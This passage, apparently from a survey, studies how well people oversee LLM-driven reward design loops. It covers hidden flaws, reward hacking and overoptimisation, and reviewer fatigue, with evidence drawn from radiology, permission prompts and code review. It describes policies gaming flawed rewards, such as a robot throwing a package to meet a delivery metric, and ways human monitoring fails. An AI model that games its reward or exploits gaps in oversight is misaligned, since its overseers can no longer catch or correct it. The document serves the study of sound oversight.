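| Reward code | Missing terms, deleted safeguards, quantities with no limit | How rewards add up over time, labels that don't match the variables, effects of the training setup |
| Alignment score from ranked rollouts | Rewards that favour behaviour a person ranked lower | Faults that the person couldn't see, behaviour unlike any of the ranked rollouts |
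| Direct measurements, such as contact force | Harm that leaves no visible trace | Anything that nobody thought to measure |

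## How more iterations change what a reviewer can catch

A reviewer who misses a fault in one iteration may notice it in the next, or may miss it every time. The loop also keeps training policies that nobody watches and choosing among them by an imperfect measure. Three small models help separate these effects. Some of their inputs are invented and others come from settings that differ from a real review, so the results are illustrations, not estimates of how often loops fail.

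### Five policies out of eighty

If a person watches only the winner of each iteration, they see 5 of the 80 candidates in a five-iteration Eureka run, or about 6%. Adding iterations doesn't change this share, which is always $1/K$ for $K$ candidates per iteration, but it increases the number of unseen policies. After 50 iterations with 16 candidates each, the person would have watched 50 policies and missed 750.

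The loop discards the losing candidates, so a dangerous one among them does no harm, but the person also never gets the chance to prefer one. Suppose one candidate in ten has a gentle gait, which the fitness function doesn't measure, and gentle candidates are neither faster nor slower than the rest. A batch of 16 contains at least one gentle candidate 81% of the time, since $1-0.9^{16}\approx0.81$, but the winner is gentle only 10% of the time. If gentle gaits are slower and the fitness function measures speed, the person will see one even less often.

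The best policy from the final iteration may also be the wrong one to check. The algorithm that Ma and colleagues published returns the reward function with the highest fitness in the whole run, which may come from an earlier iteration. Someone who reviews only the final iteration could approve a reward function that the algorithm does not return.

Large batches are a design choice, and they seem to help little on simple tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a test in which Eureka tried 16 candidates on each of ten robot-arm tasks. The arrangements ranged from one iteration of 16 to 16 iterations of one. The arrangement hardly affected the best success rate on seven tasks, and the single batch of 16 did worst on the other three. A person who watched the winner of each iteration would see one of the 16 policies in the single batch and all 16 in the longest sequence.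 But the longest sequence would require 16 viewings instead of one, and its training runs could not happen in parallel.

### Missed once or missed every time

For the second model, let each iteration add a flaw with probability 0.2, and let a review catch any given flaw with probability 0.7. The next revision removes whatever the reviewer caught. If every later review is a fresh chance to catch an old flaw, the average number of flaws left after iteration $n$ is

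$$E_n=0.3\,(E_{n-1}+0.2)$$

The expected number of undetected flaws starts at 0.06 and levels off at about 0.09, however long the loop runs. But if the reviewer can never catch a flaw after missing it once, each iteration adds $0.2\times0.3=0.06$ flaws to the total, which reaches 0.3 after 5 iterations and 3 after 50.

In practice, reviewers probably miss some flaws they could catch later and others they would never catch. In the middle row of the table, the reviewer still catches 70% of flaws at first sight, but a third of the missed flaws are permanently invisible.

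| Average number of surviving flaws | After 5 iterations | After 50 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Every review is a fresh chance | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| A third of misses are permanent | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| All misses are permanent | 0.30 | 3.00 |

After many rounds of review, nearly all the surviving flaws are ones the reviewer can't notice, even if they were a minority at the start, because more rounds help only with flaws the reviewer can notice. If the first reward function contains two noticeable flaws, an average of only 0.005 of them remain after five reviews, whereas two flaws that the reviewer can't notice would both remain.

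Whether a miss repeats depends mostly on its cause. A reviewer who briefly looked away can catch the fault next time, but one who has only video will miss excessive force in every round. Eureka's humanoid run contained both kinds of flaw. The person noticed the deleted height penalty at the first opportunity but missed, in three reviews, that the foot penalty used the wrong numbers. If each review had an independent 70% chance of catching that error, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. One example chosen with hindsight can't test that assumption, but it seems more likely that the person couldn't have seen the error in the material they were reviewing.

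For simplicity, the model keeps the catch rate at 0.7 throughout, although the reviewer's attention may fall over a long session. Only the reviewer removes flaws in the model, but a language model that rewrites the code may also delete a bad term by accident. If every invisible flaw had a 10% chance of disappearing this way in each iteration, the total would level off at about 0.6 instead of growing forever. This helps with flaws that don't affect fitness, but a flaw that raises fitness is less likely to disappear, because the loop will tend to keep the candidates that have it.

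Selection also makes such flaws more likely to enter. Suppose each of 16 candidates has a 0.2 chance of containing a certain flaw. If the flaw doesn't affect fitness, the winner has it 20% of the time. If the flaw guarantees a higher score than any sound candidate's, the winner has it whenever at least one candidate does, which is 97% of the time. The 0.2 in the model could therefore be much too low for the flaws that matter most.

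### The best of sixteen

The third model estimates how much true quality a loop gains when it picks the best of $n$ candidates by an imperfect judgement. It assumes that the candidates are independent and that true quality and judged quality are both normally distributed, with correlation $r$. The chosen candidate is then, on average, $r\,m_n$ standard deviations of true quality better than a randomly chosen one, where $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. For 16 candidates, $m_n$ is about 1.77.

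| Candidates | Perfect judgement | $r=0.78$ | $r=0.26$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.38 | 0.46 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.63 |

The values 0.78 and 0.26 are the two raters' correlations with benchmark scores on the robot-arm and humanoid tasks. They are only stand-ins for $r$, because they are rank correlations across many methods and tasks, and the humanoid score was flawed. Candidates in a single batch are also more alike than those clips were, so they are probably harder to tell apart.

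Even so, at $r=0.26$, choosing from 400 candidates brings an average gain of 0.77, slightly less than choosing from four at $r=0.78$. In this model, a camera angle or a force reading that improves the judgement can raise the gain more than training a hundred times as many candidates.

The winner will also look better than it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the reason in a simple form. Let the judged score be the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normal and centred on zero. A candidate with score $\hat{x}$ then has an expected true quality of

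$$\hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

A candidate can score highest because it is good or because noise raised its score, and most winners benefit from both. The fraction in the formula equals $r^2$. The scores are more spread out than true quality by a factor of $1/r$, so the winner of 16 appears to lead by $1.77/r$. Its true lead is $r^2$ times that, which gives the $1.77r$ used above.

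Suppose the noise varies as much as the quality does, which makes $r$ about 0.71. The best of 16 candidates then appears 2.5 standard deviations better than average but is actually 1.25 better. With 80 candidates, the figures are 3.4 and 1.7. The real gain is larger, but so is the gap between the apparent and real gains, because a larger batch contains more extreme luck as well as better candidates.

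Ma and colleagues train five new policies with the final reward function. This removes one source of noise, since a reward function that scored well because of one lucky training run is unlikely to score as well in five more. Retraining can't correct a fault in the fitness function, because the same function scores the new policies.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao and colleagues found that the normal model, in which more selection always produces some real gain on average, is too optimistic. They studied reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people to produce the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score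 first rose and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

When they sampled $n$ answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the gold score closely followed

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{with}\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selection moves the output from what the model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is lost. The formula, fitted on selections from up to 1,000 answers, then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For 16 answers $d$ is about 1.4, and for 60,000 it is about 3.2. Whether 16 is too many depends on the quality of the reward model, since larger reward models trained on more data held up better under selection.

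Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to behaviour unlike that in the small model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the small model may learn to favour length, and selection will eventually produce answers that are long and bad. The humanoid that threw a package to its goal is a similar case. A package's final position is a reasonable test of delivery as long as policies carry or push the package, but not once a policy learns to throw it.

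A stronger result suggests that nearly any substitute for what people want can fail like this. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently can avoid this only if one of them is constant, meaning it rates all policies equally. If only a limited set of policies is allowed, some useful pairs of reward functions never disagree in this way.

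A reward design loop trains a limited set of policies, but the set grows with every iteration. Sixteen policies form 120 pairs and eighty form 3,160, so the fitness function has many more chances to rank a pair in the wrong order. Most of these errors are harmless because neither policy in the pair has the highest score. But the loop selects the highest-scoring policy, so errors at the top of the ranking are likely to affect its choice.

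The definition is deliberately strict, and a proxy can be hackable without ever causing trouble. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. Average speed, for example, tracks traffic flow fairly well when people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. By this standard, ending a loop with a somewhat overrated policy would not count as hacking if that policy were still better than the one the loop started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that feedback can repair a reward function well enough to rule out hacking in this weaker sense.

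### What fresh feedback can repair

In a human feedback mode, the person judges new behaviour in every round, so the measure of quality doesn't stay fixed while the policy moves away from it. Gao and colleagues estimated how much this should help. For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gold score contains $\log d$ where the one for selection contains $d$. If the total distance is split evenly over $k$ rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh feedback in each, and if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the final score becomes

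$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The benefit of extra rounds is therefore $\beta d\log k$. Each round adds less than the one before, so going from one round to five adds more than going from five to twenty. Extra rounds also don't change $\alpha$, which includes the loss from ordinary noise in the judgements. Fresh feedback should help with new kinds of behaviour that the old measure scored wrongly, but not with errors that the judge repeats in every round. Gao and colleagues calculated this benefit without testing it in an experiment, and they expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

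Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model through four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the current model produced new answers, the larger reward model compared them, and the researchers trained a new reward model before optimising again. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth in every variant they used. For most variants, the gains diminished after three rounds.

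Wolf and colleagues found that training on the comparisons from all rounds together worked far better than the alternatives, including training on only the latest ones. Eureka's standard prompt keeps only the latest feedback, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that extending the history to four turns was one of the few changes that clearly helped. Wolf and colleagues also found that a model trained from the previous round's version often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, while restarting from the original model was safer but limited how far it could improve. RDA, the method with a model judge, starts each new policy from the best earlier one, so it might have the same problem, although nobody seems to have tested this.

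The amount of feedback sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem much like the selection among sixteen candidates, as a choice among independent normal draws on the basis of noisy comparisons. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ here stands for how far optimisation may move the policy from its starting point. Moving further than the comparisons can support brings no extra benefit and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again from a large reward model, the best real gain followed the predicted pattern closely. But $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% over that range, which is a poor return on 500 times as much feedback.

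The same quantity, applied loosely to REvolve, where volunteers make 200 comparisons per generation, rises by about 17% between the first generation and the seventh. But the theory assumes that someone chooses the comparisons in advance, while REvolve's volunteers compare whatever the search has just produced, which may well be more informative. A written comment can also convey more than a choice between two videos. All three papers used models as judges, so none measured how real people's errors change over many rounds.

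### Why later iterations gain less

Reward design loops show a similar slowdown. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports diminishing returns over its five iterations. The paper suggests this is likely because most generated reward functions are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights instead of changing the structure.

Some slowing would happen even without this, because a search that keeps its best result so far has a harder result to beat after each improvement. If five batches of 16 were independent random draws from the same normal distribution, the best result after the first batch would be, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The next four batches would raise it by 0.30, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.08. A flattening curve is therefore weak evidence that the later revisions were small, since revisions as large as the first ones could also fail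 to beat the best result.

On the benchmark's robot-arm tasks, iteration didn't clearly beat sampling without feedback. One round of 80 candidates had about the same average success as five rounds of 16. Ma and colleagues had found an advantage for iteration with GPT-4. The benchmark used a newer language model, which may write better first attempts, and several of its tasks were easy enough for most setups to solve.

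The benchmark team also measured how far the best reward function of each iteration was from the reference reward. The distance is 0 if two reward functions favour the same policies and about 0.7 if they are unrelated. On the robot-arm tasks, Eureka, RDA and CARD averaged about 0.2. Over five iterations, the average for each of the four methods tested rose by at most 0.06. This is consistent with small revisions, but two reward functions can be equally far from the reference and still differ a lot from each other. The measurement also covered only situations that a competent policy visits, so a changed weight that matters only after a robot has fallen might not affect it.

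### Small changes to the code, large changes in behaviour

Late iterations may need less review. If only a few weights change and the score barely moves, a person who approved the third version has already seen most of the fifth. A reviewer can check two changed numbers much faster than a new function, and such small changes are presumably less likely to introduce a new term with a sign error.

The reply's weakness is its assumption that a small edit has a small effect. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot to show that changing a single value can matter. When cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a simplified reward that counts every room equally never ranks two sets of rooms the wrong way round. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the simplified reward becomes hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom higher than cleaning the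 kitchen alone, although the two rooms together are worth only 2.5.

To see the effect on policies, suppose the robot trains on the detailed values and has enough battery to clean either the attic and bedroom or the kitchen. The attic and bedroom are worth 2.5 together, so the best policy is to clean them if the kitchen is worth 2, and to clean the kitchen if it is worth 3. Raising the kitchen's value from 2 to 2.4 doesn't change the best policy, but the smaller increase from 2.4 to 2.6 does. The size of an edit doesn't predict whether the policy will change, because that depends on how close the alternatives are in value.

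Eureka's revisions show the same effect. Success in the kettle and throwing tasks rose sharply after GPT-4 changed only the weights. These were early revisions of human-written code, so they don't show how often late adjustments have large effects, but they give reviewers a reason to watch the video even when only the weights have changed.

Small late gains also deserve more suspicion than large early ones. Suppose the noise in a judgement always has a standard deviation of 0.5. Early on, when the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, about 80% of the winner's apparent lead is real. Later, when the candidates are more alike and the standard deviation of their true quality is 0.25, only 20% is real. The benchmark paper also suggests that its model judge's weakness on high-scoring policies could limit how good a policy such a search can reach.

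Behaviour can also change abruptly after long steady progress. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a flawed reward led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases, the true reward rose with the flawed one, then suddenly collapsed while the flawed one kept rising. A reviewer who watched only the early improvement would have approved the method just before it failed.

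Most of the benchmarked methods also train every policy from scratch, so the fifth version is a new policy trained on a slightly different reward function, rather than an adjusted copy of the third. Even two training runs on identical code can produce different gaits, so approval of the third version applies to the fifth only if someone has checked that the two behave alike.

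## What repeated approval does to human attention

In the simple model of repeated review, the reviewer had the same 70% chance of catching a noticeable flaw in the first round and in the fiftieth, but real people are less consistent. Psychologists have measured how catch rates change in tasks such as reading mammograms and searching pictures of luggage, and the field data come from programmers who supervise coding agents. Nobody seems to have run such experiments on people who review reward functions or rollouts, so the evidence applies to reward design only by analogy.

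How well the analogy fits depends on the review. The reviewer has to see many similar items, most of them acceptable. A person who watches the five winners of one Eureka run sees far fewer items than the hundreds in a typical search experiment, but an engineer who signs off on loops for dozens of tasks might come close. The fault also has to be visible, because paying attention can't reveal a force that the video doesn't show. The reviewer must be able to reject an item, since someone who only picks the better of two rollouts can't become reluctant to report a fault. Research on machine advice applies only if something in the loop works as advice, such as a high fitness score or the language model's explanation of its own code.

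### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. When the researchers mixed targets of different frequencies in the same task, people missed 52% of the rarest kind. So a reviewer who often reports awkward gaits could still miss the one clip in a hundred where the robot hits the patient.

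These people could study a still picture for as long as they liked. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, found that people also miss rare hazards in brief views of changing road scenes, which are more like rollout videos than still pictures are.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. Six of the hospital's radiologists later read the same 100 images in one laboratory session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven were clearly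 visible to a trained eye. The two settings also differed in other ways, but radiologists would probably try harder in routine work, where they believed the patients were real.

| Task | Missed when more common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, one frequency at a time, Wolfe and colleagues | 7% (in 50% of pictures) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Mixed targets, Wolfe and colleagues | 11% (in 44%) | 52% (in 1%) |
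| Cancers, Evans and colleagues | 12% (in 50% of cases) | 30% (in about 1%) |
| Banned items in a luggage-screening game | 8% (each in over 1% of bags) | 73% (each in under 0.15%) |

The last row comes from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, which reports on data from the game's players. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity might not explain the whole gap.

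### Seeing a fault and reporting it

A person can miss a target because they can't tell it from its surroundings, or because they want more evidence before they report it. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose that each rollout gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks, and that they reject it if the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions are normally distributed, the share of bad results they reject ($r_B$) and the share of good ones ($r_G$) are

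$$r_B=\Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right)\qquad\qquad r_G=\Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $d'$ is how well the reviewer can tell bad from good, and $c$ is the threshold. Raising $c$ lowers both rates.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while $d'$ showed no reliable change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Still, the pattern suggests that when faults are rare, people remain able to recognise them but become less ready to report them.

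The mammogram results fit this only partly. $r_B$ fell from 88% in the laboratory to 70% in routine work, and $r_G$ fell from 27% to 20%. A change in threshold alone would have lowered $r_G$ to about 10%. So the radiologists may also have become somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of image apart, although 50 normal cases are too few to be sure. The two rates were still 50 points apart in routine work, whereas rubber-stamping would have made them equal.

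Caruso and colleagues also found that the threshold rises more when people learn after every answer whether they were right. They mostly learn that there was nothing to find. People who review rollouts rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect in reward design.

Without feedback, the shift can even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories. As one category became rarer, people began to count more borderline cases as belonging to it. A reviewer who did this would start to reject gaits they would have accepted in the first round. If the loop asked for a comment every time, the language model would then keep changing a policy that was already fine. In search tasks, withholding feedback seems to remove the usual bias without reliably reversing it. Spotting a collision is a search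 task, but deciding whether a gait looks natural is closer to sorting, so a reviewer could become too lenient about collisions and too strict about gaits.

### What happens as the loop improves

When the feedback loop works, flaws become rarer, and each good rollout gives the reviewer more reason to expect another. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that performance changed by degrees with how often a target appeared, so the reviewer's catch rate would probably fall gradually over many reviews.

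Even if the reviewer misses a larger share of bad policies, fewer may get through when the loop produces far fewer of them. At the radiologists' error rates, a reviewer who checks 1,000 policies, 500 of them bad, would miss 12% of the bad ones and approve 60. If only 10 were bad, the reviewer would miss 30% and approve 3.

The reviewer's objections, however, are now mostly wrong. Given 10 bad policies and 990 good ones, a reviewer with the radiologists' error rates in routine work would reject 7 bad policies and 198 good ones. After a few weeks of rejecting 28 good policies for every bad one, most people would start to object less, and their colleagues would probably encourage them to. Evans and colleagues point out that caution about reporting very rare events is usually sensible. It isn't when a single miss can do serious harm, as with a robot that injures a patient.

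### Attention that drifts

Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for occasional signals, tends to decline the longer a person monitors. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that participants in vigilance studies had to catch signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a screening image stays visible until the expert moves on. A rollout video falls between the two, because a stumble may last half a second but the reviewer can replay the clip if they suspect they missed something.

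Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether drifting attention could explain the low-prevalence effect. Their 60 participants each completed 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. A quarter of the searches were followed by a question about whether the participant had been thinking about the task. Participants were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect.

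The evidence that people miss targets when their minds wander is stronger than the evidence that rare targets make their minds wander. For searches that contained a T, the best-fitting model did not include rarity as a cause of either mind wandering or lower accuracy. The researchers also could not control mind wandering and relied on participants to report it.

Drifting attention can look just like a raised threshold for reporting a problem. Someone who answers "nothing there" whenever their mind wanders will miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, just as they would if they had become more cautious about reporting. The difference matters in a reward loop because a cautious reviewer who noticed an odd movement and let it pass could still describe it if a colleague asked, while a reviewer who wasn't paying attention could not.

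### Advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

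The ten correct suggestions at the start are like several iterations in which the fitness score matches the video. By the time the score is wrong, the reviewer has good reason to trust it. Something similar may have happened on a small scale in Eureka's humanoid run, when the person accepted GPT-4's explanation for the alternating legs because the video seemed to confirm it.

Other experiments found much weaker effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people's accuracy in interpreting X-ray images rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI system's feedback was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students,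 incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

In both of these experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. This may partly explain the smaller effects, because *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists deciding first among the things that reduce over-reliance. Reward design loops usually reverse this order, and have already scored and picked the winner by the time a person watches it.

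*What is Human in Judgment?* measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, are probably more common in reward design, where people can easily mistake a high fitness score for proof that nothing is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. In a reward loop, rejecting a policy can take much more effort than approving it, because approval finishes the job while rejection may mean writing a comment and waiting hours for another training run.

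### Permission prompts

Coding agents provide the closest field data, because programmers using them must repeatedly approve a language model's proposed actions. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

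According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are routine and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so that figure alone doesn't prove fatigue. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are not passive in general. A plan is easier to form an opinion about than a single shell command, and rejecting one early saves work later. The difference suggests that a reviewer might engage more with a proposal for the next reward function than with a series of small edits to its code, although nobody has tested this.

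To find out whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. They therefore did worse on the commands where a second check would have helped most. Adding their judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

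The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like declining vigilance, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who met it after 50 prompts may have been faster and more careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected 3% of them, matching the overall rejection rate among ordinary users, the gap between $r_B$ and $r_G$ was about 11 points on average and only 2 late in a session, which is close to rubber-stamping.

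The testers worked in a test environment where their own projects weren't at risk, and Anthropic used the result to justify a product change. Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, a model graded the severity, and people who choose manual approval may do different work than people who use auto mode.

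### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Many users stop reviewing individual actions. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic analysis, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic's figure for people with roughly 750 sessions was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so the increase in automatic approval isn't enough to show growing complacency.

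The most likely explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Interrupting takes more attention than clicking a button because the user has to notice the problem without a prompt. An experienced user of a reward design loop might similarly let several iterations run and stop the loop when a gait looks odd.

Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, which go wrong more often, so a higher interruption rate needn't mean better supervision. The rise in automatic approval is ambiguous too. According to Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), manual approval was the default, so some people may simply have changed a setting they never liked. Neither an interruption rate nor an approval rate shows whether people objected at the right moments.

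### Twice the code and the same number of comments

Code review is a slower kind of approval, in which one programmer checks another's proposed change (a pull request). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI. Ten months later they had done so, and AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

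| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled their silent approvals. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, but because the total grew so much, the number with a comment must have risen by about two thirds across the company. Reviewers were still paying attention, but they had a fairly fixed amount of it, and the work outgrew it. The number of pull requests that no person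 reviewed rose about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were more lenient towards AI code as such. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, and received about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for open-source AI research projects. People reviewed AI pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The contributors who automated most, whom the paper calls fleet operators, had a review rate below 30%. Their rate was already low, at around 50%, in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went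 through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it and found nothing wrong. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is consistent with careful review. It could also mean that the code was good enough to need little review, or that its faults take longer to surface. He et al. warn that their measures miss defects and maintenance problems, and that they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

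Losing written comments would matter more in a human feedback mode than it did at this company. A silent approval still lets a pull request through, but it gives a language model no guidance for revising a reward. If one engineer has to watch twice as many loops, the loops may keep running with half as many useful comments per policy.

Software companies disagree about how involved people should be in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people involved at every step. The company StrongDM has instructed its agents that people must not review code.

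### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring a person to oversee a fallible algorithm, the usual remedy among legal scholars, can make matters worse. He writes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. A reviewer who adds no protection can still make a flawed system look legitimate. If policymakers assume that oversight works, they will feel safe adopting algorithms they would otherwise have rejected, and the vendors and officials responsible will face less accountability for the harm.

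The same objection applies to reward design loops. A company could report that a person approved the robot's behaviour in every iteration, and this would probably reassure a customer. But the report would be just as true if the reviewer had watched fifty videos without any force readings and approved them all.

The best reply is that Green's first claim is too general. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four had experts working on tasks that suited their expertise. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker bias than the other six. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it, such as people guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. On this view, many experiments show what happens when people have no reason to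 care. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. It is easy to check whether a drawer is open, for example, but not whether entry 54 of a robot's observations is a foot sensor.

Expertise and a realistic task don't guarantee good oversight, though. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists were doing familiar work, and wrong suggestions still cut their accuracy almost in half. Many studies in this debate also address a different question from Green's. The X-ray experiment compares people with and without a machine's help, and its figures imply that the help is beneficial overall as long as the machine is right more than about a quarter of the time. To make a case for oversight, researchers need to compare a machine with a reviewer to the same machine without one. Anthropic's testers would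 have added 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's performance. The radiologists in routine work, by contrast, found 70% of the inserted cancers, so they can protect patients even when cancer is rare.

Green's point about accountability holds even where reviewers do help. If the robot from Eureka's humanoid run had later hurt someone because of the faulty foot penalty, the builders could still have pointed out that a person had repeatedly given feedback.

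## Ways to keep a reviewer's decisions effective, and how to test them

A company could answer Green's objection by showing that its reviewers reject bad results and that their comments change the final policy. Several changes to a reward design loop might make both more likely, but researchers have tested only a few of them, mostly in loops without people.

### Comparing with the last approved version

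Deletions from code are hard to notice, so programmers use tools that list every added, deleted or altered line. In a reward design loop, these tools should compare each new reward function with the last one a person approved, because small changes can add up between reviews.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, give two such comparisons from CARD, their loop without human feedback. As a robot arm learned to unlock a door, two revisions changed the weight on the distance between the gripper and the lock from −1 to −0.5 and then to −0.1. A person who compared only the last two versions would see a fivefold cut, but one who had approved the original would need to know that the total cut was tenfold. A comparison with the original would also show a new bonus of 10, which the robot earns when the lock is near its goal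 position and the gripper is partly closed.

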